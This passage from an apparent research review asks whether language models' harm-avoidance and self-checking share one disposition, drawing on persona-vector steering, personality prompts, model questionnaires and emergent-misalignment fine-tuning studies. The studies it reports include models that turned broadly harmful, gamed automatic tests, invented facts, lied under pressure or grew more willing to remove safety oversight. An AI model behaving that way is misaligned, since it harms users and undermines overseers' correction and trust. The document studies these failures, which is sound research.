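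The confidence direction from Cheng and colleagues would be a good candidate for steering, because it changes both expressed doubt and rechecking. An effect on refusals would be hard to interpret if the model also reasoned for longer, so the experiment should include a condition in which the model answers immediately. If steering towards doubt still raised refusals of harmful requests in that condition, and raised them more than refusals of harmless ones, longer reasoning could not explain the result. If the effect appeared only when the model could reason before answering, deliberation would be a more likely link between the two kinds of caution than a common disposition.

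## Whether personality traits bind the two together

A careful person might double-check a sum and also lock away the cleaning products when children visit. If a language model had a similar disposition, making it more conscientious should make it refuse more harmful requests and catch more of its own errors. Researchers can test this by steering a model towards a trait or describing the trait in its prompt. They can also give many models a questionnaire and check whether self-reported readiness to refuse correlates with self-reported readiness to admit mistakes.

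Most of these studies use the Big Five traits of human psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Conscientiousness and neuroticism both resemble caution. A conscientious person is organised, dutiful and thorough, while a neurotic person worries easily and is alert to threats.

### How to extract a persona vector

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) presents an automated way to turn a trait's name and description into a direction. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to both poles of each Big Five trait and describes the steps. A strong language model first uses the description to write five pairs of system prompts (instructions a model receives before the user's first message). One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other suppresses it. The same model also writes 40 questions whose answers might reveal the trait,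 along with a rubric for scoring the answers from 0 to 100.

The model under study then answers half the questions under both kinds of prompt. The researchers subtract its mean activation over the trait-suppressing responses from its mean over the trait-expressing ones. The resulting difference-in-means direction comes from text the model writes in character rather than from the last token of a prompt, so it can include any habit that tends to accompany the trait in those responses.

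To choose a layer, Feng and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 7B at five layers. Steering at layer 20 gave an average trait score of 71, compared with 50 to 57 at the other four. They then validated the vectors on the 20 held-out questions, where adding a valid vector should raise the trait score and subtracting it should lower it.

| Vector | Subtracted | Unsteered | Added | Added at double strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
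| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Anthropic validated vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in the same way. Steering with the hallucination vector, for example, made the model invent information. The vectors also activated before a response began, so Anthropic could use them to predict the character the model was about to adopt.

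Subtracting the "dependable" vector, which represents high conscientiousness, makes the model less dependable, but adding it has no visible effect because the unsteered model already scores 93.5. Feng and colleagues suggest that assistant training has already pushed this trait close to its maximum. Experiments that lower conscientiousness may therefore be more informative than those that raise it.

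The model easily became careless but resisted becoming self-interested, and Feng and colleagues attribute that resistance to safety training. If the training had strengthened a single general carefulness, it might have protected against carelessness too. But a poor vector for self-interest would also explain the low scores, so this is only a hint that the two are separate.

### Steering towards conscientiousness

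In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared trait vectors with the refusal direction and measured how steering along the trait vectors affected safety. They computed each vector from 200 pairs of high-trait and low-trait examples. The mean pairwise cosine between the five trait vectors was about 0.09 in Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.08 in Gemma 3 27B.

A broad cautious character that shaped several traits should have produced more overlap, but a mean near zero can hide positive and negative values that cancel out. In every model examined, the neuroticism vector pointed away from the vectors for conscientiousness and extraversion, so the two traits that most resemble caution, neuroticism and conscientiousness, are opposed. Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5 7B, where "nervous" had a positive cosine with "careless". They suggest that text about anxious people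 often describes them as inattentive or clumsy.

In Llama, conscientiousness was the trait most strongly opposed to the refusal direction, and neuroticism was the only one aligned with it. If nothing else mattered, this would be enough to predict how steering affects refusal. For a persona with several traits, Li and colleagues add the unit vectors $\hat{\mathbf{v}}_t$, each with a sign $d_t$ of $+1$ for a high level of the trait or $-1$ for a low level. The activation's component along the refusal direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ then changes by

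$$\alpha \sum_t d_t\,(\hat{\mathbf{v}}_t \cdot \hat{\mathbf{r}})$$

High conscientiousness contributes a negative term, so the model should refuse less. Low conscientiousness contributes a positive term, so it should refuse more.

In the test of behaviour, the models responded to about 380 prompts covering eight areas of safety, such as violence, privacy and medicine. Llama Guard 3 classified each response as safe or unsafe. With no persona, Llama gave unsafe responses 3.3% of the time.

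| Persona in Llama 3.1 8B | Unsafe when a system prompt describes it | Unsafe under steering |
|---|---|---|
| High conscientiousness and high agreeableness | 3.8% | 81.8% |
| Low conscientiousness | 41.4% | 29.5% |
| Mean of 24 personas | 17.3% | 61.8% |

Li and colleagues call the first row the "prosocial persona paradox". Prompting Llama with a description of a rule-following, cooperative assistant left it almost as safe as it was with no persona, but steering it towards the same traits produced the least safe persona of all. A difference in strength is unlikely to explain the reversal, because the researchers matched how strongly the two methods expressed the persona on harmless prompts for the first two rows. When they reduced steering to a quarter of its usual strength in another control, it was safer than prompting on average, but the personas' safety rankings under the two methods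 were still nearly opposite, with a correlation of −0.90. The reported p-value of 0.037 is consistent with a comparison of only five personas.

These results do not show that conscientiousness by itself makes Llama unsafe. The worst persona is also highly agreeable, and an agreeable character might comply with a harmful request to please the user. Steering also made Llama unsafe in 61.8% of cases on average across very different personas. According to the formula, low conscientiousness should have moved Llama towards refusal, but it raised unsafe responses from 3.3% to 29.5%. Steering itself apparently caused much of the increase in unsafe responses, as *The Rogue Scalpel* would predict, and the choice of trait made the increase larger or smaller. The controls described above concern the strength of steering, whereas a comparison with random vectors would show how much of the effect is specific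 to the traits.

Steering had little effect in the other standard models. Steered personas all gave unsafe responses between 9.5% and 11.7% of the time in Gemma 3 27B, and between 1.5% and 5.2% of the time in Qwen3.5 27B. Yet the trait vectors were arranged similarly in all four models, so their arrangement alone cannot predict how steering affects safety. Li and colleagues limit their geometric explanation to single traits in Llama. They found the same signs in Qwen3.5 9B, but combinations of traits did not behave as simple addition would predict.

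The paradox also appeared in DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B, a reasoning model, when steered at four times the usual strength. With the conscientious and agreeable persona, 60.0% of its responses were unsafe, compared with 28.8% for a neutral persona and 9.4% for low conscientiousness. QwQ 32B, another reasoning model, showed no clear paradox, and only 9.3% of its responses were unsafe overall.

QwQ's written reasoning contained more reminders of safety policy and more self-correction than DeepSeek's, even though DeepSeek reasoned for longer. This could suggest a link between self-checking and harm-avoidance, but the evidence is phrase counts from two models. Reconsidering whether to help with a crime is also different from rechecking a calculation.

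Steering towards dependability improves accuracy only slightly, if at all. Feng and colleagues had models set the steering strength for each trait on each question, and on TruthfulQA the models used more of the "dependable" vector. Accuracy rose from 63% to 66% in Qwen2.5 7B and stayed at 53% in Llama 3.1 8B. Li and colleagues used different vectors and strengths, so the Llama results from the two studies do not directly compare the two kinds of caution.

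### Describing the trait in a prompt

In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) changed traits only through the system prompt. The prompt for low conscientiousness has the model call itself "extremely" messy, irresponsible, lazy, negligent and careless, among other adjectives. They tested GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and other models on general knowledge, truthfulness, moral judgement and hazardous knowledge. They also challenged the models' answers and recorded how often the models changed them.

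Lowering conscientiousness reduced scores by 20 to 40 percentage points on the safety benchmarks and substantially on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Raising it had smaller effects. On questions about moral duties, GPT-4.1 gained 3.5 points and Llama 3 70B gained 6.9, while Llama 4 lost a little.

Li and colleagues found a similar danger when they prompted models with a persona low in conscientiousness. Their four standard models gave unsafe responses 35% to 47% of the time with this persona, which was always one of the two most dangerous single-trait personas. Together, the studies seem to support a common disposition, because a model playing a careless character makes more mistakes and also gives more harmful answers.

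The evidence from Fitz and colleagues is weaker than the size of the drops in score suggests. Their benchmarks are multiple choice and do not measure refusal, admissions of ignorance or rechecking. One of the safety benchmarks, WMDP, tests knowledge that could help build a weapon, so a lower score does not mean a model is more dangerous. A model told to act carelessly may choose wrong answers because a careless character would. Fitz and colleagues raise a related possibility, that the persona makes models underperform on tasks they could do.

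One of the combined personas reduced moral judgement much more than accuracy. This persona, which has low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism, lowered commonsense morality scores by 26.4 points in GPT-4.1 and 22.0 in Llama 3 70B, but lowered MMLU scores by less than 3 points in both models. A careless character therefore does not always make a model much less accurate.

Other traits also changed truthfulness. High extraversion lowered TruthfulQA scores by 4.6 to 9.4 points with little effect on general knowledge. Asking Llama 4 for a medium level of agreeableness raised its TruthfulQA score by 9.2 points, while its MMLU score fell by 0.9. The size of these effects suggests that conscientiousness is not the main personality trait behind truthful answers.

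### Why prompting and steering can disagree

Words such as "irresponsible" and "negligent" in a persona description imply an attitude to other people's safety, from which the model can infer how such a person would respond to each request. Models probably interpret these descriptions in similar ways. Li and colleagues found that when personas were set by prompting, their ranking by danger was similar across models, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.96.

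A steering vector contains only the average difference between the two sets of examples, with no description for the model to interpret, and that difference may omit the judgement that makes a conscientious person refuse to help with a crime. Li and colleagues also found that, at the layers most important for safety, activations from two prompting methods had cosines of 0.83 to 0.92 with each other, while steered and prompted activations had cosines of only 0.11 to 0.20. Steering Llama towards conscientiousness therefore puts it in a different internal state from asking it to be conscientious.

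The examples used for extraction may also explain why the vector opposes refusal. A dependable response to a harmless question usually completes the task, while a careless one may neglect it. Subtracting the careless from the dependable could leave a direction that partly represents doing what the user asks. Strengthening that direction on a harmful request would then lead the model to comply. Researchers could test this by adding harmful requests to the extraction set, with refusals as the conscientious responses, and checking whether the vector still opposes refusal.

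### Which questionnaire items go together?

Both methods impose a character on a model, so neither shows which traits occur together in models as developers release them. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, studied this with 300 questionnaire items about behaviour typical of language models, such as over-refusal and unrequested disclaimers. The 25 models came from 17 developers, and each answered every item 30 times. Contreras then ran a factor analysis on 240 of the items to find groups of items, called factors, that rise and fall together. An item loads on a factor if it belongs strongly to that group.

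Statements about refusing, such as "I would rather over-refuse than under-refuse," loaded on a factor that Contreras calls Guardedness. Statements about acknowledging errors directly, or re-examining the evidence when a user objects, loaded on a different factor, called Deference. Models that agreed with these error-related statements received lower Deference scores.

The error items shared the Deference factor with items about discussing sensitive topics when the user has a legitimate reason. Models that describe themselves as open about their mistakes therefore also tend to say they are willing to discuss such topics. If a single cautiousness disposition were behind both, they would tend to say they are less willing. One item does link self-checking to harm-avoidance, because a stated preference for being accurate over being agreeable loaded on Guardedness. But that factor also includes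 items about an impersonal style, so it covers more than caution.

The correlation between the two factors was only 0.09 in the factor analysis, but it was −0.64 across the 25 models when Contreras averaged each model's answers into scores. Admitting errors lowers the Deference score, so the negative correlation means that models that reported refusing more also tended to report being better at admitting and checking errors. This looks like evidence for a common disposition.

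### A habit of agreeing

Some models tend to agree with questionnaire items regardless of their content. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, show how much this can matter. They gave 206 open-weight models a questionnaire that included pairs of items with opposite meanings. A model that agrees with both items in a pair is probably agreeing out of habit. The researchers scored 183 of the models on two scales, one for claims of distress and loss of control and the other for claims of warmth and meaning. Neither scale concerns caution.

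The two scales had a correlation of 0.36, which fell to 0.03 after the researchers controlled for this habit. The standard formula for such a correction is

$$r_{AB\cdot q} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{Aq}\,r_{Bq}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{Aq}^2)(1-r_{Bq}^2)}}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the scales and $q$ is the measure of agreeing. Raw scores had a correlation of about 0.6 with $q$. If that holds for both scales, the habit alone would produce a correlation of $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, exactly the observed value. An analyst who did not check for it could conclude that a single trait lay behind both scales. The correction is imperfect, since the measure of agreeing uses only four items.

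The same problem could affect the questionnaire that Contreras used. Its scoring key reverses all 26 Deference items and none of the 16 Guardedness items. A model that agrees with everything therefore gets a low Deference score and a high Guardedness score, which makes the correlation between them more negative. This habit of agreeing could produce the observed −0.64 alone only if its correlation with each score were about 0.8 in magnitude. Agreement also raises Boldness and Verbosity scores, so the habit should make both correlate with Guardedness, but those correlations were weak. The habit probably explains only part of the result.

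A bias toward flattering self-descriptions could explain more. Every model scored below 2 on Deference, on a scale from 1 to 5, which means that they all agreed with most of the statements about admitting errors, giving balanced assessments and so on. Such statements flatter an assistant. The differences between models may mostly reflect how strongly each one agreed.

These self-descriptions also had little connection with behaviour. Contreras collected 2,500 replies to everyday requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them. Averaged over the five factors, the correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09. For Guardedness it was −0.14 (95% confidence interval −0.49 to 0.16), although human raters and language-model judges agreed fairly well about which models were guarded (correlation 0.63). Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than average, but people rated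 it slightly more guarded than average.

On the four requests designed to reveal guardedness, the correlation with self-report was 0.35, but it was not significant after correction for multiple tests. With only 25 models, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship. The ratings also did not cover admitting errors, so they cannot show whether models that hold back more are better at self-checking. The questionnaire is therefore better evidence of how developers have trained models to describe themselves than of a disposition behind their behaviour.

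### Three meanings of "conscientious"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "conscientious", which could mean careful about errors, dutiful towards the user or careful about harm, and each meaning leads to a different prediction.

| Meaning | Refusals of harmful requests | Self-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Careful about errors | No direct effect | More |
| Dutiful towards the user | Fewer | More checking of work, but perhaps fewer admissions of ignorance |
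| Careful about harm | More | No direct effect |

The definitions mostly concern errors and duty. Feng and colleagues define "dependable" by planning, reliability, responsibility and attention to detail, without mentioning harm to others. The steering results in Llama fit duty towards the user best, because a model with a strong disposition to complete its assigned task should refuse less often. The prompting results fit carefulness about harm better, probably because a description such as "irresponsible" suggests someone who does not mind hurting people.

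The prompt for low conscientiousness is a poor test of carefulness about errors. It includes "careless" and "negligent" but also "extremely unsure", so it encourages both less care and more self-doubt. These are opposite changes in self-checking, and we cannot tell from a fall in accuracy which one caused it.

Deleting a user's files without permission is a mistake, a failure of duty and a harm. All three meanings therefore predict the restraint that Anthropic found when it steered Claude Mythos Preview with rigor vectors, so destructive actions by agents don't distinguish between them. Harmful requests are more informative because the user wants the model to go ahead, so duty towards the user conflicts with avoiding harm.

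Neuroticism fits carefulness about harm better than conscientiousness does. Feng and colleagues' definition of "nervous" includes concern about potential problems and vigilance to threats, and in Llama, neuroticism was the only trait aligned with refusal. But the neuroticism vector points away from the conscientiousness vector in every model that Li and colleagues examined, so in those models, worrying about danger and working carefully do not seem to come from one cautious disposition.

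## What emergent misalignment shows about errors and harm

If one disposition drives both harm-avoidance and self-checking, fine-tuning a model to make mistakes should also make it more harmful, and sometimes it does. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples may behave harmfully in unrelated conversations, which is called emergent misalignment. The bad examples are usually errors, such as vulnerable code, poor medical advice or wrong solutions to mathematics problems.

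One explanation of emergent misalignment is that training on errors lowers a general carefulness that had also kept the model from doing harm, as we would expect if harm-avoidance and self-checking shared a cautiousness disposition. The LessWrong post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* defends a related view. The other explanation is that the model learns to play a character who gives wrong answers on purpose. Such a character would do other harmful things too, but training on honest mistakes should not teach the model to play it.

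### Insecure code and the teaching control

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code. The answers contained security flaws that the user had not asked for and the answers did not mention. On unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model sometimes suggested violence as a way to make quick money or called for the eradication of humanity. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Training on secure code did not have this effect.

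The often-quoted misalignment rate of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on the 48 preregistered questions. When they repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, untruthful answers on TruthfulQA rose by 19.5 percentage points and deception by 23.1, so falsehood and harm increased together in this model. Only 2 of the 12 open models they tested became misaligned consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters.

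Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same kind of insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code to use in teaching, such as in a computer security class. This model did not become broadly misaligned, even though its answers were just as insecure. This suggests that writing bad code is not enough to erode caution.

The control shows that the meaning of the code in its context matters. However, it does not distinguish carelessness from malice, because a model that supplies a flaw on request has neither made a mistake nor deceived anybody. Some misalignment may also remain undetected. Schreiber and Goldstein note that when a related method excuses the bad behaviour in the training prompts, targeted prompts can still bring it out.

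### Bad advice and harmless mistakes

Turner and colleagues (2025) produced a stronger effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in those experiments, models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. But advice that could injure or bankrupt the user is both wrong and dangerous, so these datasets cannot show whether the error or the danger causes the misalignment.

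Harmless mistakes provide a better test. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including mathematics, and had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect answers. Training GPT-4o on the incorrect answers caused a similar degree of misalignment whatever the subject, and more than training it on insecure code did. One model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

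Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, varied how wrong the training answers were. They had a model answer questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sport incorrectly, then rewrite its answers three times to make them worse. They sorted the answers into five sets by how wrong they were and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each. After training on the mildest arithmetic errors, 4% of Qwen's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. After training on the worst, more than 60% were, though the model lost little general ability.

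They also measured how much probability the original model gave to each set's answers when it could choose the correct ones instead. In all four subjects, the less probability it gave the answers, the more misaligned it became after training on them (correlations above 0.8 in magnitude on the questions from Betley and colleagues). The trained model gave wrong answers when writing freely but still favored the correct ones in multiple-choice questions, so it had not simply forgotten how to do arithmetic.

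Training on flawed mathematics does not always have this effect. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on another set of wrong solutions and found an average misalignment rate of 0% on the eight original questions, although deception still increased. The two studies used different models, mistakes and training settings, any of which might explain the difference.

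### Comparing features before and after training

To find out what fine-tuning changes inside the model, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activity over 44 test prompts had increased. They steered the original model along each of the top 1,000 features, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. Subtracting these features from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

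The most effective feature was the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chat data it activates on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a role. Steering GPT-4o along this feature made it answer like a comic villain. The change in this feature alone separated every misaligned model examined from every aligned one. Most of the other nine features concern sarcasm, satire or fiction, and none seems to represent carelessness.

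In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering along a single feature made as many as 62% of answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

A search among features that had become more active could not have found a carefulness feature that had weakened. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines features that had become less active. Strengthening several of them, including ones related to being a helpful assistant, could realign the misaligned models. But weakening many of the same features in the original model did little to misalign it. Losing these features therefore contributes to emergent misalignment, but doesn't seem to be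 enough to cause it.

Steering also affected errors and harm separately. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal actions without making it less accurate, while a feature for sarcasm and satire increased factual errors. If one disposition produced both kinds of caution, changing its strongest feature should have raised errors and harm together. The models trained on insecure code were also less likely to give incorrect answers than those trained on bad advice, but they more often expressed a desire for control or violated privacy.

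#### Subtle and obvious errors

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write two kinds of incorrect answer. The obvious errors were often absurd, such as telling somebody never to see a doctor, while the subtle ones included plausible technical detail. Training on subtle errors led to slightly more misalignment. The difference may be partly due to scoring, because models trained on obvious errors gave more satirical answers, which the judge classed as incoherent. Training on obvious errors also strengthened features for sarcasm, while training on subtle ones strengthened a feature for understatement.

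This seems to conflict with Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' finding that worse errors do more damage. However, GPT-4o wrote the subtle errors itself after being told to be wrong, so it may well have recognised them as wrong even if a reader would find them hard to notice.

#### How little good data reverses the effect

Wang and colleagues then took the model misaligned by insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct data. About 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. The same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which used risky data and a Qwen model, 40 good examples were enough to reduce misalignment by a large amount.

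Retraining on health advice nearly removed the harmful answers, but after longer training the model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The habit of writing insecure code can therefore partly survive when the broader harm is nearly gone.

### Do evil, sycophancy and hallucination rise together?

Anthropic used its persona vectors to study fine-tuning in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some training sets demonstrated a bad trait directly, and others contained only mistakes in a particular subject. A model trained on wrong answers to school mathematics problems showed evil, sycophancy and hallucination, although the problems did not obviously contain any of these traits. Anthropic could also predict which traits a dataset would induce by measuring how strongly the data activated the corresponding vectors.

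Hallucination is a failure of self-checking and evil a failure of harm-avoidance, so their joint appearance is what a common disposition predicts. To test whether the traits regularly change together, one needs many models and datasets. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets, including several of Anthropic's, and scored eight behaviours separately. For each behaviour $b$ they computed

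$$\Delta_b=\frac{r_b(M')-r_b(M)}{1-r_b(M)}$$

where $r_b(M)$ is the rate of the behaviour before fine-tuning and $r_b(M')$ the rate afterwards. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model shows the behaviour every time. They left out questions on the subject of the training data.

| Model | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.730 | 0.438 | 0.643 |
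| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.406 | 0.127 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.320 | 0.223 | 0.172 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.271 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.262 | 0.173 | 0.088 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.200 | 0.116 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.032 |

Hallucination and dangerous content correlate at about 0.95 across these eight models. The correlation is 0.90 without Ministral, which also lost nearly seven points of general ability. The bad answers caused most of the increase in hallucination, which rose by 0.254 on average after training on them, compared with 0.029 after training on good answers to the same prompts.

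That is weaker evidence for a common cause than it looks, because some models change more than others under the same fine-tuning, which alone would make any two behaviours correlate. The behaviours also didn't always change together. Across individual fine-tuned models, the rate of misaligned answers to the eight original questions explained 77% of the variation in hallucination, 43% in sycophancy and only 28% in deception. Gemma 3 4B hallucinated much more after fine-tuning, but its sycophancy hardly changed.

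The hallucination score is also a limited measure of self-checking, because Domingues and colleagues calculated it only from questions the model answered. The score can rise because the model makes more mistakes or because it attempts questions it used to decline. Only the second would show that the model had become less willing to admit ignorance.

### Carelessness or ill intent?

Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn many characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning strengthens those that make the training answers more probable. One can write the choice between a malicious character $M$ and a careless one $C$ as an update of odds, although gradient descent does not literally calculate it:

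$$\frac{P(M\mid D)}{P(C\mid D)}=\frac{P(M)}{P(C)}\prod_i\frac{P(y_i\mid x_i,M)}{P(y_i\mid x_i,C)}$$

The data $D$ consist of prompts $x_i$ and answers $y_i$. In a made-up example, a careless programmer might leave a flaw in 30% of programs and a saboteur in 90%. Each flawed program then triples the odds of sabotage, and each sound one divides them by seven. These effects cancel out when about 64% of the programs are flawed, so a dataset with flaws in every program is overwhelming evidence of sabotage. In the teaching control, the user asks for the flaw and either programmer would supply it, so the odds don't change.

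This account also makes sense of the results from mixed datasets, because careless people make mistakes only some of the time. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment once 75% of the code was insecure, or once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong.

#### Mistakes that the model believes

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested the difference between a careless person, who believes the wrong answer, and a liar, who knows it is wrong. They used 12 facts for which Qwen3.6-27B strongly preferred the true version. For each fact, they created two datasets that asserted the same falsehood. For the first, they told a model to answer as if the falsehood were true and never to acknowledge that it was false. For the second, they described a world in which it was true. They removed these prompts before fine-tuning.

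The coherent story led to less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and the model believed the falsehood more deeply. With the first kind of dataset, misalignment had a correlation of 0.96 with how strongly the model still represented the true fact. Neither dataset contained explicitly harmful material, so harmful content cannot explain the difference.

If wrong answers reduced a general carefulness, the model's belief in them should have mattered less. The result is better evidence that something like dishonesty links errors to harm. The test is imperfect because the datasets also differed in wording. Belief also cannot explain the whole difference, since misalignment rose more slowly with the coherent stories even when the remaining belief in the truth was equal.

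#### Mistakes that people make naturally

The reverse test would be to train a model to be careless, without any suggestion of ill intent, and then check for harm. Wang and colleagues came close to this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on people's naturally occurring mistakes, using about 5,000 poor solutions to mathematics problems and 6,000 vulnerable functions from public code. When they excluded models that had become incoherent, less than 1% of answers were misaligned, and the toxic persona feature was not very active.

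This favours ill intent as the explanation, but the models had little time to learn from the mistakes. Some became incoherent after only 5 to 10 training steps, including some trained on good human answers. Wang and colleagues think the unfamiliar style of human writing may have caused this, and they do not rule out emergent misalignment from human errors.

One of Anthropic's datasets provides contrary evidence. It teaches a model to invent information, which is a failure of self-checking rather than an obvious attempt to hurt anybody. Domingues and colleagues found that it shifted five other behaviours (deception, discrimination, abuse, hostility to human oversight and dangerous content) by an average of 0.31. Deception often changes most, but it cannot account for the whole average, because even if it had shifted by the maximum of 1, the other four would have averaged $(5\times0.31-1)/4\approx0.14$.

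Training a model to hallucinate can therefore make it more harmful. It is less clear whether the training teaches carelessness, because confidently inventing facts can also look like lying. Only 8% of answers to the original eight questions were misaligned, so a villainous character does not fully explain how these models behave.

#### Skill before harm

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training. On average, the models that became misaligned had learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code before misalignment became detectable. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 93% by step 8 of 40, when it was still no more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. If a single disposition controlled errors and harm, we would expect them to grow together, unless harm appears only after the disposition has changed a great deal.

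A loss of safety training cannot explain the effect either. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. In *An Emergent Mirage*, the misaligned Qwen model mostly gave harmful answers to harmless questions, while its responses to harmful questions stayed largely the same. But other models do become less safe on harmful requests, as the rise in dangerous content in the table above shows.

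#### Is there a single character at all?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model adopts a new character. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, they measured how far each test prompt lay from the training prompts in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more evil responses, and the rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73. Prompting a model to be evil did not produce this pattern.

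Rewriting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, also cut misalignment by about half on average, even though the content stayed the same. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions behind misalignment from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. Ablating the insecure-code direction in the medical model made it more misaligned.

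A malicious character or a general loss of carefulness should affect behaviour everywhere, so these findings count against both, and at least as strongly against the loss of carefulness. They suggest that a model learns something closer to "answer badly in situations like these". However, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) finds that general misalignment fits the training data better than narrow misalignment and is more robust to disturbance, which would explain why models answer badly in such varied situations.

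A third possibility is that fine-tuning damages the model's usual character without replacing it. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade and Zhou, 2026) reports that misaligned models described their identity inconsistently and recognised their own text only about as well as chance. Training models to recognise their own text reduced misalignment. On this account, the model loses a protection, as it would if it became less careful, but that protection is a stable identity rather than a habit of checking.

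### Does a harmful model stop checking itself?

Most of the evidence in this direction concerns honesty. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on Anthropic's flawed mathematics and then pressured it to deny facts it had been given. It scored 34.3 for honesty, compared with 56.9 after training on correct mathematics. Training on flawed mathematics did not reduce honesty on the part of the test about disinformation.

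Lying under pressure is different from failing to check. The test measures whether a model's answers contradict its own belief, so a model can do badly on it while judging the facts well. The same applies to the deception scores from Domingues and colleagues, which rose in all eight models, though only slightly in Qwen3.8 27B.

Increasing a model's honesty can also leave much of its harmful behaviour in place. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the trained model towards honesty with a vector from the original model raised honesty to between 75% and 79%, well above its level before training, but removed only about half of the misaligned answers, leaving between 21% and 24%.

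The closest measurements of admitting ignorance come from models that learned to cheat. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that exploited the automatic tests instead of solving the problem. The model scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but it became more likely to invent facts about events after its training cut-off and to answer confidently when finding the answer would have required tools it did not have. A model in the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat showed only the second change. Both models were also more willing to remove safety oversight, so their harm-avoidance had weakened in a narrower way.

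Wang and colleagues also steered the original GPT-4o along the toxic persona feature. The model invented more facts about later events but did not pretend more often to have used a tool. A deception feature had a strong effect on the tool test. The toxic persona therefore affects one form of admitting ignorance and not another, which is a weaker link than one would expect if harm-avoidance and self-checking shared a disposition.

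In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models rated themselves on scales such as harmless to harmful and honest to dishonest. Their average self-rated misalignment rose from near zero to 0.53 after training that misaligned them, then fell to 0.19 after realignment. These shifts were in the right direction, so the models kept some ability to judge their own behaviour, although a model playing a villain might also describe itself as one.

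Self-review can also help during training. In *Emergent Alignment*, Kolář (2026) had a model review its own reasoning and outputs, and trained it away from those it judged unethical. This steered the model towards ethical behaviour in the insecure-code setting. The model was judging ethics, though, so the experiment does not show that checking for factual errors would have the same protective effect.

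None of these experiments measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that activity along an "overconfidence" persona vector increased as the training answers became more wrong, but a model can sound more confident without becoming worse at estimating its chance of being right. The experiments also did not measure how often an emergently misaligned model rechecks a calculation or corrects a mistake during written reasoning. A model playing a saboteur might check its work carefully to make its wrong answers convincing.

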